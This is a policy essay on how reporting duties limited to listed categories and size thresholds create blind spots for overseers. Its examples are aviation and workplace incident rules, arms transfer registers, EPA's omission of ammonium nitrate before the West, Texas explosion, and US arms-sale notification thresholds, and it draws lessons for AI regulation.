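# Reporting Rules That Cover Only Listed High-Risk Categories, and What They Miss

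## What a category-based reporting rule is

A category-based reporting rule is a legal duty to disclose only activities or events in categories that lawmakers named in advance. For example, an airline has to report a near collision, and an employer has to report a death at work. Recent laws on artificial intelligence, including California's SB 53, take the same form. The overseer, meaning the agency that receives the reports, learns about what is on the list. A blind spot is activity that matters to the overseer's task but that the rule does not bring to its notice. The size of the blind spot depends on drafting choices that can look minor.

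### The parts of a rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers civil aviation, is a good example. It requires people in certain jobs, but not passengers, to report safety events, which it calls occurrences. Those who must report include the pilot in command; air traffic staff; airport safety staff; people who design, build, maintain or certify aircraft; and ground crews who fuel, load, de-ice and tow them.

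The listed categories come under four headings: the operation of the aircraft, its technical condition and repair, air navigation services, and aerodromes and ground services. Each heading has examples, such as collisions, fuel problems or structural defects, and the European Commission draws up the detailed list. Some AI laws list uses of a system, such as screening job applicants. Others list dangerous capabilities of a model, such as being able to help someone mount a cyberattack, whether or not anyone has tried to use it that way.

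People must report an occurrence in a listed category only if it "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety". This condition is the regulation's reporting threshold, the size, value or severity at which people must report a listed item. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value. The aviation test is looser, since somebody has to judge what counts as significant. Britain's workplace accident rule, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR), comes closer to the definition. North East Lincolnshire Council's *Accidents and incidents* explains that an employer must report an injury that keeps a worker away for more than seven days.

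The next element is the trigger, the moment from which the duty to report runs. Under the aviation regulation, a person has 72 hours to report after becoming aware of an occurrence, and the organisation that collects the report has up to another 72 hours to pass it on. The EU's aviation safety agency interprets "becoming aware" narrowly in EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*. Under that interpretation, the deadline starts running when someone in the organisation identifies the occurrence as belonging to a mandatory category, so if nobody does, no deadline is ever missed.

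The report usually goes to the employer's own system first, then to the national aviation authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the organisation. The regulation covers only civil aircraft, and it excludes some types of those unless a member state chooses to include them. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety in Britain, RIDDOR does not require anyone to report accidents to members of the armed forces on duty, or events that firms already report under certain other laws, such as those on nuclear installations and merchant shipping.

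These six parts determine whether an event reaches the overseer. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and identified seven design choices. Some of these concern more than whether an event gets reported: the system's purpose, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The purpose affects much of the rest. People who fear a fine don't report mistakes that others could learn from, and Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed for both learning and punishment. The aviation regulation states that its sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame.

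### Catch-all duties and voluntary reports

Legislators can instead impose a catch-all duty, which requires a firm to report anything the overseer would reasonably want to know, whether or not it is on a list. Principle 11 of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, requires a financial firm to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". The duty covers the firm's unregulated activities and other companies in its group. Such a duty specifies little in advance. In the summary table in the FCA's *PRIN Sch 2 Notification requirements*, the column for the trigger event repeats the phrase about reasonable expectation, and the column for the time allowed contains only the word "Appropriate".

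The FCA uses both kinds of duty. Its handbook lists events that a firm must notify, from insolvency petitions to fraud by staff, and also gives examples of what to report under Principle 11, the open duty. Since 1 June 2026 those examples have included numerical thresholds. For instance, a firm should give notice of circumstances that may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, or that may lead to a redress bill of £10 million or half the product's annual revenue. A case below these thresholds may still need reporting, because the FCA introduces its examples with the words "includes, but is not limited to". A firm that expects to pay £8 million still has to consider whether the regulator would want to know.

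The aviation regulation requires a voluntary reporting channel beside the mandatory one, for occurrences that the mandatory system may miss and for people it does not require to report. Whether people use such a channel depends a good deal on what they stand to lose. Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied the design, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, so drafters cannot count on voluntary reports to cover what they leave off the mandatory list.

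### The case for lists

Nobody can name every danger in advance, and this is the obvious complaint against lists. There are good reasons to write them anyway.

A firm needs to know what the law requires of it, and so does the official who has to prove a breach. Wei and Heim recount what happened when America's road safety regulator left unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems had anything to do with safety, and they answered requests in confusing language. One of them later recalled vehicles for exactly the issues the regulator had identified. Even the FCA, with its open duty, expects its redress reforms, including clearer guidance on what to escalate and when, to give firms more certainty.

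Broad reporting rules can also overwhelm the overseer. Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-inclusive criteria "risk drowning signal in noise", and broad duties cost money to run. They propose starting with a tightly defined set of harms, studying the reports that come in, and widening the criteria as the evidence warrants. California's legislature did something similar with its data breach law, which it amended several times as new threats appeared. This approach is sensible, but reports under a narrow rule mostly concern harms the rule already lists, so an overseer who studies only those reports will learn much more about the listed harms than about the missing ones.

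Penalties don't require a list of reportable events, so the argument from penalties is weaker than it looks. RPC's *FCA fines finance director for failing to blow the whistle* reports that in 2015 the FCA fined Craig McNeil, formerly of Keydata Investment Services, £350,000 and barred him from senior functions. The grounds were an open-ended duty of disclosure much like Principle 11, together with a duty of skill and care. McNeil needed the regulator's approval for his post, though, and a regulator without that power has less leverage. It also seems unfair to punish a firm for failing to guess what an official wanted to know, and in the United States an open-ended duty may be harder to defend on constitutional grounds. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts more readily uphold a compelled disclosure if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and a list of events fits that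 description better than a duty to anticipate a regulator's wishes.

The remaining argument for a short list is secrecy, but a legislator can protect secrets by limiting who reads the reports, without shortening the list. When a firm reports only the listed events, fewer copies of its trade secrets and security weaknesses exist to leak. Bommasani and colleagues think that firms can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. Under the European Union regulation, authorities receive individual reports, a restricted circle of interested parties can ask for some of the information, and the public gets aggregated figures.

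A blind spot, in the sense used here, is an incident that the rule does not bring to the overseer's notice, whether or not the public knows about it. An engine failure that nobody had to report is therefore a blind spot even if a newspaper covers it, while one reported confidentially is not, because the overseer sees the report. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology, and an overseer that keeps everything confidential loses their help.

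### Four ways out of sight

The authorities learn of an aviation hazard outside the mandatory categories only if someone reports it voluntarily. Some kinds of harm are more likely to be left off a list than others. The legal scholar Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk-based regulation tends to hide harms that are hard to quantify, and the marginalised people who suffer them. Near misses, events that could have caused the harm a rule is about but did not, are also easy to leave out. RIDDOR covers some of them as dangerous occurrences, which Pembrokeshire County Council's *Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* describes as events that injured nobody but could have.

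An incident can fall below the reporting threshold. Under RIDDOR, an employer does not have to report an injury that keeps a worker off work for six days unless it is one of the specified kinds. HSE's *Types of reportable incidents* states that not all accidents need a report. A threshold set at serious harm can exclude most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

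An activity can go unreported if someone decides that it doesn't belong to a listed category, and the firm concerned often makes that decision. EASA expects each aviation organisation to collect safety information in one pool and then determine which items need a mandatory report. The carmakers who denied that their defects concerned safety were making the same kind of decision. The wording of a definition can encourage firms to classify events as unreportable. Some American states once excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies then didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research in which states that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. That figure counts complaints, not breaches, but it suggests that the wording affected more than reporting.

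An event can also fall outside the rule because the person involved is exempt. A soldier on duty and a factory worker may suffer the same injury from the same machine, but RIDDOR requires a report only for the factory worker. The exemption applies however severe the injury is and however honestly it is classified.

### From 1,000 events to 144 reports

To see how these losses combine, suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in a year. Of these, 60% fall in listed categories. Of the listed events, 30% pass the threshold, and firms correctly classify 80% of those that pass. No exempt parties are involved, and every firm reports whatever it recognises as reportable.

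| Test | Events that face it | Share that pass | Events that remain | Events lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In a listed category | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| At or above the threshold | 600 | 30% | 180 | 420 |
| Correctly classified | 180 | 80% | 144 | 36 |

Each rate applies to what the previous step left. The threshold removes nothing from the 400 unlisted events, because the rule sets no threshold for them. Likewise the 80% describes only the 180 events that the rule really covers. (In a real company someone would probably classify the event before measuring it against the threshold. The order in the table is logical and not a timetable.) The rates therefore multiply:

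$$1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 144.$$

A firm in this example could truthfully claim that it classifies four in five reportable events correctly, and the overseer would still hear of only 14.4% of the harm. Perfect classification would add 36 reports. Lowering the threshold so that half the listed events pass would add 96. If exempt parties accounted for a tenth of the events, spread evenly across the steps, about 130 reports would arrive instead of 144.

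The overseer sees only the last number, 144, and cannot work back to 1,000 without the rates, which are not in the reports. The same 144 reports could come from 144 events under a rule that captures every event, or from 14,400 under one that captures one in a hundred.

Zero reports are even harder to interpret. The rule yields no reports of an unlisted kind of event, however often it happens. Listed events can also go unreported. If each event independently has a 14.4% chance of being reported, ten events would produce no reports about 21% of the time. Poor compliance makes the problem worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people comply with even some mandatory duties, such as reporting adverse reactions to vaccines, and they add that a firm has to be equipped to notice an event before it can report one. A year without reports could mean that no harm occurred, that the harm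 was off the list, or that nobody recognised it.

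## Choosing which activities to list

In the worked example, 400 of the 1,000 harmful events never reached the overseer because nobody had listed their category. In the two cases below, one on weapons and one on chemicals, drafters started from a recent disaster, borrowed from existing lists, and left out or removed items that governments or an industry would not accept. Drafters rarely choose categories by surveying and ranking every possible harm.

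### Seven kinds of heavy weapon

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, sixteen months after Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army it had equipped largely from abroad. The Assembly asks every member state to report its arms imports and exports each year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The register's original seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers.

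The Register was meant to build confidence between governments, which largely explains its choice of categories. A government that fears invasion wants to know whether its neighbour is buying tanks and aircraft. Such weapons are also large and fairly few, and national armed forces hold nearly all of them, so a ministry can count them without much trouble. Five of the seven categories match those in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact governments had signed the year before. The negotiators in New York could therefore draw on categories that the United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted.

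That list suited a fear of invasion, but it is a poor fit for many current wars, which depend heavily on small arms and light weapons. These range from pistols and rifles to light mortars and portable missile launchers. Armies, civilians, security companies and rebel groups all hold them in large numbers. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* that both legal and illegal flows of these weapons play a critical role in prolonging conflicts. In Haiti, gang violence killed at least 5,601 people in 2024, and reports on the seven categories probably could not have helped anyone foresee it.

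It is less certain how much of the violence the weapons themselves cause. UNODA calls illicit flows of small arms "a central driver of armed conflict". Adedeji Ebo, the UN's deputy disarmament chief, was more careful, calling the spread of firearms "both a symptom and a driver" of current crises, according to a UN summary of his Security Council briefing. Wars create demand for guns, so a country may be full of guns because it is at war. Either way, an overseer who wants early warning of war needs to know where the guns are going.

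Groups of government experts review the Register every few years, and small arms entered it through these reviews. In 2003 the experts invited willing states to add small arms as background information. A standard form followed in 2006, and in 2016 the experts recommended a trial of the present "7+1" formula. UNODA now requests small-arms data alongside data on the seven categories, but small arms have never become an eighth category.

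Some governments want to keep the Register narrow. In a United Nations transcript of a General Assembly committee debate, one delegation is sceptical of widening its scope because others had used the Register to set the terms of arms embargoes. A government that expects others to use a list against it has a good reason to keep the list short, even if it does not object to the report itself.

### The same list in a binding treaty

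The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013, reused the seven categories and added small arms on equal terms. Reporting to the Register is a political commitment, and a state that sends no report breaks no law, but the treaty makes reporting a legal duty. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) reproduces Article 13(3), under which each party "shall submit annually" a report on its exports and imports. A party may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, and it may send the same data it sends to the Register. Two other UN instruments on small arms date from 2001. The Programme of Action is a political commitment, while the Firearms Protocol binds its parties to act against illegal manufacture and trafficking.

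The treaty binds only its parties. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counted 118 parties in August 2026. Another 25 states had signed without ratifying, and 52 had done neither.

Adding small arms to the original seven categories made a large difference to which states have something to report. Stohl and Bramlett examined 50 public reports on trade in 2024. Of these, 35 listed exports, and all 35 included small arms, while only 22 included any heavy weapons. Forty-six states reported imports, and 23 of them listed only small arms. Under the original categories, half of the importing states could truthfully have reported no imports. These figures count states, not weapons, so they don't measure how much of the trade the old list missed, but they show that many countries take part in the arms trade only through small arms.

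Compliance is uneven. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), 70 of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 (61%) had filed it by late August 2026. The rate for 2015, the first year, is 87%.

The decline is smaller than it looks, because states keep filing late reports for years. The ATT Secretariat notes that the rate for 2021 rose from 62% to 72% after the first count. Measured at the first conference of the parties after each deadline, the rate was 72% for 2015 and between 54% and 64% for the later years that Nijs charts. Membership has also changed. Of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015, 83% had reported for 2024 by early 2026. The total at that time implies that only about half of the 52 states that joined later had done so. The Secretariat points out that many newer members have no established system of export control, and a government without one has little to draw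 on for a report. But newness doesn't explain every missing report. In October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett found 23 parties that had never filed, and those in the Americas had owed reports for almost ten years on average.

The voluntary Register has a lower reporting rate. UNODA recorded submissions from 65 states in 2024, about a third of the UN's members, down from 74 the year before. A legal duty to report probably helps, although governments that join a treaty on arms transparency are likely to be more willing to report anyway.

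UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Giezendanner and colleagues, however, find that several major exporters and importers of small arms do not report consistently or publicly. Both can be right because a warship adds far more to the volume of trade than a crate of rifles does. A register could therefore capture 90% of the volume and still miss most of the rifles.

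Even a complete report on small arms would leave out much of what an overseer needs. Giezendanner and colleagues point out that states do not provide information through the UN instruments about end users, brokers, transit or refused export licences. This information matters more for rifles than for tanks, because a tank sold to a government usually stays with its army, while a rifle can pass through several hands and the danger depends on who ends up with it. The drafters added small arms to a reporting system designed for tanks without adding the information needed to judge whether a transfer is dangerous.

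### An unlisted fertilizer in Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the small town of West, Texas, heated a store of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. About thirty tons exploded, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. Four school buildings, a nursing home and an apartment complex stood near the plant. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules, gives its full account in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

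The company had filed a federal accident plan, though for a different chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program applies to facilities that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance. They must assess its hazards, including the worst-case release, prepare an emergency response, and send EPA a plan, which they renew at least every five years. West held more than 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a listed gas, and filed plans for it in 1999, 2006 and 2011. It also stored between 80,000 and 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, but filed no plan for it because EPA had not listed it. The 2011 ammonia plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, and did not mention fire or explosion.

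EPA focused on the listed chemicals. It eventually cited the company for failing to renew its ammonia plan in 2004, after a change of ownership. The ammonia tanks withstood the blast, as a trade association noted in Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*.

Congress started the list in 1990 by naming 16 substances and telling EPA to add others. One of the 16, methyl isocyanate, had killed thousands of people six years earlier when it leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In choosing additions, EPA had to consider how severe the immediate health effects of a release would be, how likely a release was, and how many people it might expose. EPA then reviewed 11 existing lists, three of them its own. Acute toxicity was generally a criterion for these lists, but only some also used flammability or explosiveness. Starting from such lists makes toxic substances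 easier to identify than flammable or explosive ones.

In January 1993, EPA proposed to list toxic substances, flammable substances and high explosives. It also considered substances that can decompose or react violently, including pure ammonium nitrate, but deferred them because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating the off-site effects of an accident. The agency said it could reconsider them if someone petitioned it or when it next reviewed the list, but it set no date.

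EPA included high explosives on the final list in 1994. The Institute of Makers of Explosives, a trade association, challenged the listing in court, arguing among other things that other agencies' rules already controlled them adequately. EPA settled and removed explosives from the list in 1998, and in return the Institute promised to improve local emergency response. Fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate was not in the class that EPA removed, so the lawsuit did not take it off the list, but the settlement removed the category closest to it.

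Past disasters only partly explain which substances get listed. Ammonium nitrate explosions at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947 each killed more than 500 people, but Congress and EPA, influenced by a more recent gas leak, did not list the substance.

After investigating West, the Board applied EPA's three factors to ammonium nitrate and found that it met all of them. The main legal difficulty is that the regulation defines an accidental release as an emission into the air, which people have generally taken to mean gases and liquids, and the fertilizer is a solid. The Board replied that EPA had set its own threshold for explosives by the blast wave they could produce at 100 metres, so the agency must once have regarded a blast as a release. That reply is fair, but the Board was writing after West, when the case for listing ammonium nitrate was easy to see. The Board's 2002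 study is better evidence that EPA could have acted earlier. In it, the Board identified 167 accidents with reactive chemicals and urged EPA to cover such hazards, which EPA had not done by 2013.

Reactive substances are hard to regulate with a list of chemical names. Many become catastrophic only when they mix with something else, or under particular conditions of heat and storage, and a list of names cannot express this well. In 2002 the Board recommended covering combinations of chemicals and process conditions, not just adding names.

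### Rules that did cover the fertilizer

The Board called the standards and guidance that covered ammonium nitrate a "patchwork," as quoted in The Synergist's *CSB* (2016). At least three federal requirements applied to the chemical in some way.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had an explosives standard that covered ammonium nitrate. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016), drawing on the Board's findings, reports that the standard required sprinklers only for bagged stocks above 2,500 tons, so it did not require them at West. The Board thought sprinklers would probably have reduced the severity of the fire and explosion. OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985, when it cited violations involving ammonia. The Board also learned from interviews that employees, and officials responsible for securing ammonium nitrate, knew little about the standard.

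The Clean Air Act also gives owners of facilities with "extremely hazardous" substances a general duty to identify the hazards and run a safe facility, whether or not EPA has listed the substance. EPA could have applied this duty to West before or after the explosion, but did not. The duty doesn't require companies to report breaches, so a company can violate it for years without EPA finding out, unless an inspector happens to visit. By contrast, Principle 11 of Britain's financial regulator requires a firm to report to the regulator on its own initiative.

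The company had told local officials in a filing that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, according to a passage of the Board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2016). The Board found no sign that anyone used the filing to plan for an accident. The reporting law exempts fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2023) later described significant confusion about the law's agricultural exemption.

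What happened to that filing weakens the claim that listing alone would have saved lives. The Board says only that a federal listing would probably have made people more aware of the danger and "perhaps could have reduced the risk". EPA's programme requires a company to work out what could go wrong and prepare a response, as well as provide an inventory. That would have helped the firefighters, who had no plan for an incident at the warehouse and did not know how urgently they needed to evacuate. But a plan as thin as West's for ammonia might have changed little.

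### Changing a list

In January 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA list ammonium nitrate. EPA amended its programme a year later without listing it, and the Board recorded that the agency planned no immediate action. In February 2023 EPA told the Board that it intended to evaluate listing the substance in a future action. The Board marked the response as acceptable and kept the recommendation open. EPA revised the programme again in 2024 and did not add ammonium nitrate.

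Industry would face a real burden. More than 1,300 American facilities store fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, according to the Board's figures in Truthout's *Even After 2013 Texas Fertilizer Explosion, Hundreds of Communities Still at Risk*. The trade association that praised the ammonia tanks estimated that a related proposal, to apply OSHA's process safety standard to fertilizer retailers, would cost more than $100 million, but that estimate comes from an opponent and concerns a different rule. Reviewing 1,300 plans, or fewer once a threshold excludes small stocks, would be unlikely to overwhelm a federal agency.

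The three lists differ a good deal in who can amend them.

| List | Who can amend it | Procedure | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | UN General Assembly | Periodic review by government experts, then a resolution | Optional small-arms data from 2003; "7+1" from 2016 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | The states parties | Consensus, or a three-quarters vote as a last resort; an amendment binds only states that accept it | Small arms included from the start, in 2013 |
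| EPA's chemical list | EPA, under criteria from Congress | Proposal, public comment and final rule, which firms can challenge in court | First list took one year; explosives came off four years later; ammonium nitrate still absent in 2024 |

EPA has the easiest task on paper, because it needs no foreign government's consent, and it once turned a proposal into a complete list in about a year. Yet it has left one fertilizer off its list, while the Register, which depends on diplomats who disagree, now includes a voluntary request for reports on small arms. One reason may be that experts review the Register on a regular cycle, so somebody has to raise the subject again. The other reason is that a voluntary request places little burden on governments, while an EPA listing imposes duties on firms that can sue. A drafter should therefore not assume that a quick procedure will produce a current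 list. This also applies to the European Commission's power to amend the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

A reused list can also stay fixed when its source changes. Article 5 of the Arms Trade Treaty bases the minimum scope of its seven categories of heavy weapons on the wording of the UN Register of Conventional Arms when the treaty came into force in 2014. If the Register's experts later widen a description, the treaty's parties don't have to adopt the change.

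### Checks for a drafter

A drafter can test a draft list against past disasters, and should go back further than the one that prompted the law. EPA could have done this quickly in 1993, and because of Texas City alone it would have had to explain publicly why it was leaving off, for the time being, a substance that had killed hundreds of people. The test won't find harms that have never happened, so the drafter should also ask who would have to file an empty report under the draft. If half of the parties would, as with the treaty's importers, the categories probably miss the part of the activity that most of them engage in.

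Anyone who borrows categories from another law should find out what information that law was meant to collect, then write down what else the new overseer needs to know. For small arms, the missing information was the end user's identity, and for reactive chemicals it is what the company stores nearby and under what conditions. Sometimes adding a question to the form will do more good than listing another category.

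Opponents of a listing often argue that another agency already regulates the activity adequately. The drafter should check that agency's threshold and exemptions, when it last inspected a typical site, and who reads the reports. At West, the drafter would have found a sprinkler rule that applied only from 2,500 tons and that the last inspection was 28 years earlier.

Some candidates will stay off the list for good reasons, including that nobody yet knows how dangerous they are. The law can require the agency to publish its reason for leaving each one off, name the evidence that would change its decision, and decide again by a fixed date. The deadline doesn't force the agency to list anything, but an official has to sign a new refusal every few years, which is harder than leaving the question open. The law can also require the same public evidence for removing a category as for adding one,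 so that an agency cannot trade a category away to end a lawsuit.

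## Setting the size at which reporting starts

Once an activity is on the list, the drafter has to decide how large a case must be to require a report. In the example of 1,000 harmful events, the threshold kept 420 from being reported to the overseer, more than any other test did.

A threshold applies to one item at a time. It therefore limits the size of any single unreported item, but not what the unreported items add up to. If *n* items each fall below a threshold *T*, then

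$$\text{unreported total} < n \times T,$$

and nothing in the rule limits *n*. With a threshold of $14 million, a hundred unreported sales could come to almost $1.4 billion. The arithmetic is the same for pounds of a chemical or, as in recent AI laws, for computing operations, revenue or casualties.

The total of all the amounts below a reporting threshold often doesn't matter. A few bags of ammonium nitrate can't destroy a town, so a rule about explosions can safely exempt them. The total does matter when small amounts cause harm together, as bombs do in a long air campaign or pollutants do in a river.

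### Notice to Congress of arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act, the main American law on selling weapons abroad, requires the president to notify Congress before concluding a large sale. Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a close ally. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), which its staff updated in March 2026, gives these thresholds:

| Buyer | Notice | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services | Design and construction | Firearms |
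|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |
| All other countries | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million | $1 million |

The firearms threshold applies only when a company sells directly to the buyer under an export licence, and the construction threshold only when the US government makes the sale. "Major defense equipment" means, roughly, weapons that cost a great deal to develop or produce. If Saudi Arabia orders $20 million of major defense equipment, the president must notify Congress, but a $20 million order for other defense articles requires no notice. If Poland, a NATO member, places either order, the president does not have to notify Congress.

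Congress has never blocked a sale through the Act's own procedure, a joint resolution that the president can veto. By long practice, however, the State Department tells two committees about a major sale before it sends the formal notice, and it generally waits if a member objects, which is known as placing a hold. The Congressional Research Service credits congressional opposition with changing the timing and contents of some sales. A sale below the threshold needs no formal notice, so members don't get this chance to hold it.

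### 4,221 transfers below the line

In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of them, mainly because of a Saudi-led coalition's air war in Yemen. The UN attributed 10,852 civilian casualties to the coalition's air strikes between March 2015 and November 2018.

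The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) is mainly about that emergency, which members of Congress had asked the office to investigate. But the inspectors also looked at sales too small to need notice. They found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE below the thresholds, with an estimated total value of $11.2 billion. The average is small:

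$$\frac{11{,}200 \text{ million dollars}}{4{,}221} \approx 2.65 \text{ million dollars}.$$

That is 19% of the $14 million threshold and about 5% of the $50 million threshold. But together these transfers were worth $3.1 billion more than the emergency package that caused the political row, although they took place over nearly three years.

Congress also learned more about the emergency sales than about the small transfers. Pompeo's declaration waived the waiting period, but he still had to notify Congress of all 22 cases and justify the emergency. Congress knew enough to pass three resolutions against the sales, though President Trump vetoed all three. The Act required no advance notice of the 4,221 small transfers.

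Some of the small transfers contained components of precision-guided munitions, the weapons at the centre of the dispute. In 2018 and 2019 an under secretary told the secretary of state that the department intended to approve more such transfers, despite the holds on larger transfers of similar items. The holds did not prevent the department from approving a series of small transfers.

The State Department Office of Inspector General does not allege that anyone split large orders to avoid reporting them to Congress, and the average transfer, about $2.7 million, is some evidence against it. About 800 transfers priced just under $14 million would have accounted for the whole $11.2 billion, so at least four-fifths of the 4,221 transfers were smaller than that. Someone who wants to stay under a threshold has little reason to go far below it. A modern air force also orders parts and repairs all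 the time, which would produce many small transfers without any splitting. Still, an average can't rule out splitting in individual cases.

The department gave two different answers. In a written reply dated 5 August 2020, Assistant Secretary R. Clarke Cooper agreed with the finding. He wrote that the department had no practice or precedent of matching its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds, and that the Act authorised it to approve these sales. A senior official gave the other answer while briefing reporters anonymously just before publication. According to Townhall's *Office of Inspector General Report Exonerates Pompeo for Emergency Arms Sale*, the official said that the inspectors had "misidentified" the cases and that the department had to explain the notification rules to them. The briefing took place on 10 August, according to a letter to Cooper from two House Democrats, Engel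 and Levin (2020).

The anonymous complaint doesn't match the published finding. The inspectors said that the transfers fell below the thresholds and that the Act did not require notice of them, which is also the department's position. Perhaps the official was thinking of an earlier draft.

The inspectors found that the department's emergency declaration met the Act's requirements and that the small approvals were consistent with the Act. They also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the precision-guided munitions in the emergency package. The legal findings should worry drafters because they mean that better compliance would not have produced any more notices.

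Nobody outside the government can say whether these two buyers were unusual. The Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* (2026) notes that the number and value of the US government's own sales to foreign buyers are not public when the sales fall below the threshold. Most sales that reach Congress are much larger. The 117 that the government notified in 2025 had an average estimated value of about $891 million.

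### Proposals to raise the thresholds

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981 and added the higher ones for allies in a law for fiscal year 2003. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed-dollar threshold every year, so Congress now receives notice of sales that it would have considered too small in 1981. Transparency International U.S. (2025), an anti-corruption group, traces the current campaign to raise the thresholds to the defence industry, whose trade association asked Congress in 2023 to link them to inflation. A House task force took up the complaint the following year.

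In July 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, H.R. 3613, by 27 votes to 23. According to *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (Shetty, 2025), it would raise the threshold for major defense equipment from $14 million to $30 million for most countries, and from $25 million to $105 million for close allies. The administration had asked for less, a threshold of $55 million or more for NATO allies. *Amendment to H.R. 5300* (Zinke, 2025) would add the same increases as H.R. 3613 to another bill.

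None of this had changed the law by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still listed the old figures. Zinke (2026) tried again in June with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed roughly doubling the thresholds for other defense articles and for construction, apparently through the annual defence bill. The House passed the defence bill in July, but Congress had not enacted it by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so any increases in the House bill were not yet in force.

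The inflation argument supports only part of the proposal. Judging by American consumer prices, $14 million in 1981 is worth roughly $50 million today, so a $30 million threshold for most countries would not even restore the original value. For allies, $25 million in 2003 is worth about $45 million today, and the proposed threshold is more than twice that. Drafters who want a money threshold to keep its real value can index it to inflation in the original law, which avoids a dispute every twenty years over how far above inflation to raise it.

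The increase may not achieve much. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3613, Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025) estimates administrative savings of less than $500,000 from 2026 to 2030. Buyers and sellers would benefit more from the end of the waiting period for some sales. But Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S. told Shetty that the bill would not speed up sales, because most delays arise inside the executive branch. Goodman opposes the bill, but the budget office's estimate still makes reduced paperwork a weak reason to pass it.

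### Fewer details about toxic chemicals

A threshold can also reduce the detail required in a report without removing the duty to report. The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register that the US Congress created in 1986, two years after the Bhopal gas leak. Industrial facilities report each year on the listed chemicals they handle, and the EPA publishes the results. A facility must usually report a chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way.

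Facilities that handled a lot of a chemical but wasted little of it could file a short form. A facility using it names the chemical and certifies that the quantities were small, but does not report how much went into the air, water and land, as it would on the long form. Until 2006 the limit was 500 pounds of waste a year for each chemical. In December 2006 EPA raised it to 5,000 pounds for facilities that released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical into the environment.

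EPA wanted to reduce paperwork and argued that the change would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted reports and facilities as well as pounds. It estimated in 2007 that short forms could replace more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 long forms, about a quarter, and that more than 3,500 facilities would no longer have to report any quantities. These are upper estimates because they assume every eligible facility would switch. The expected saving was about $5.9 million a year, or less than $900 per facility.

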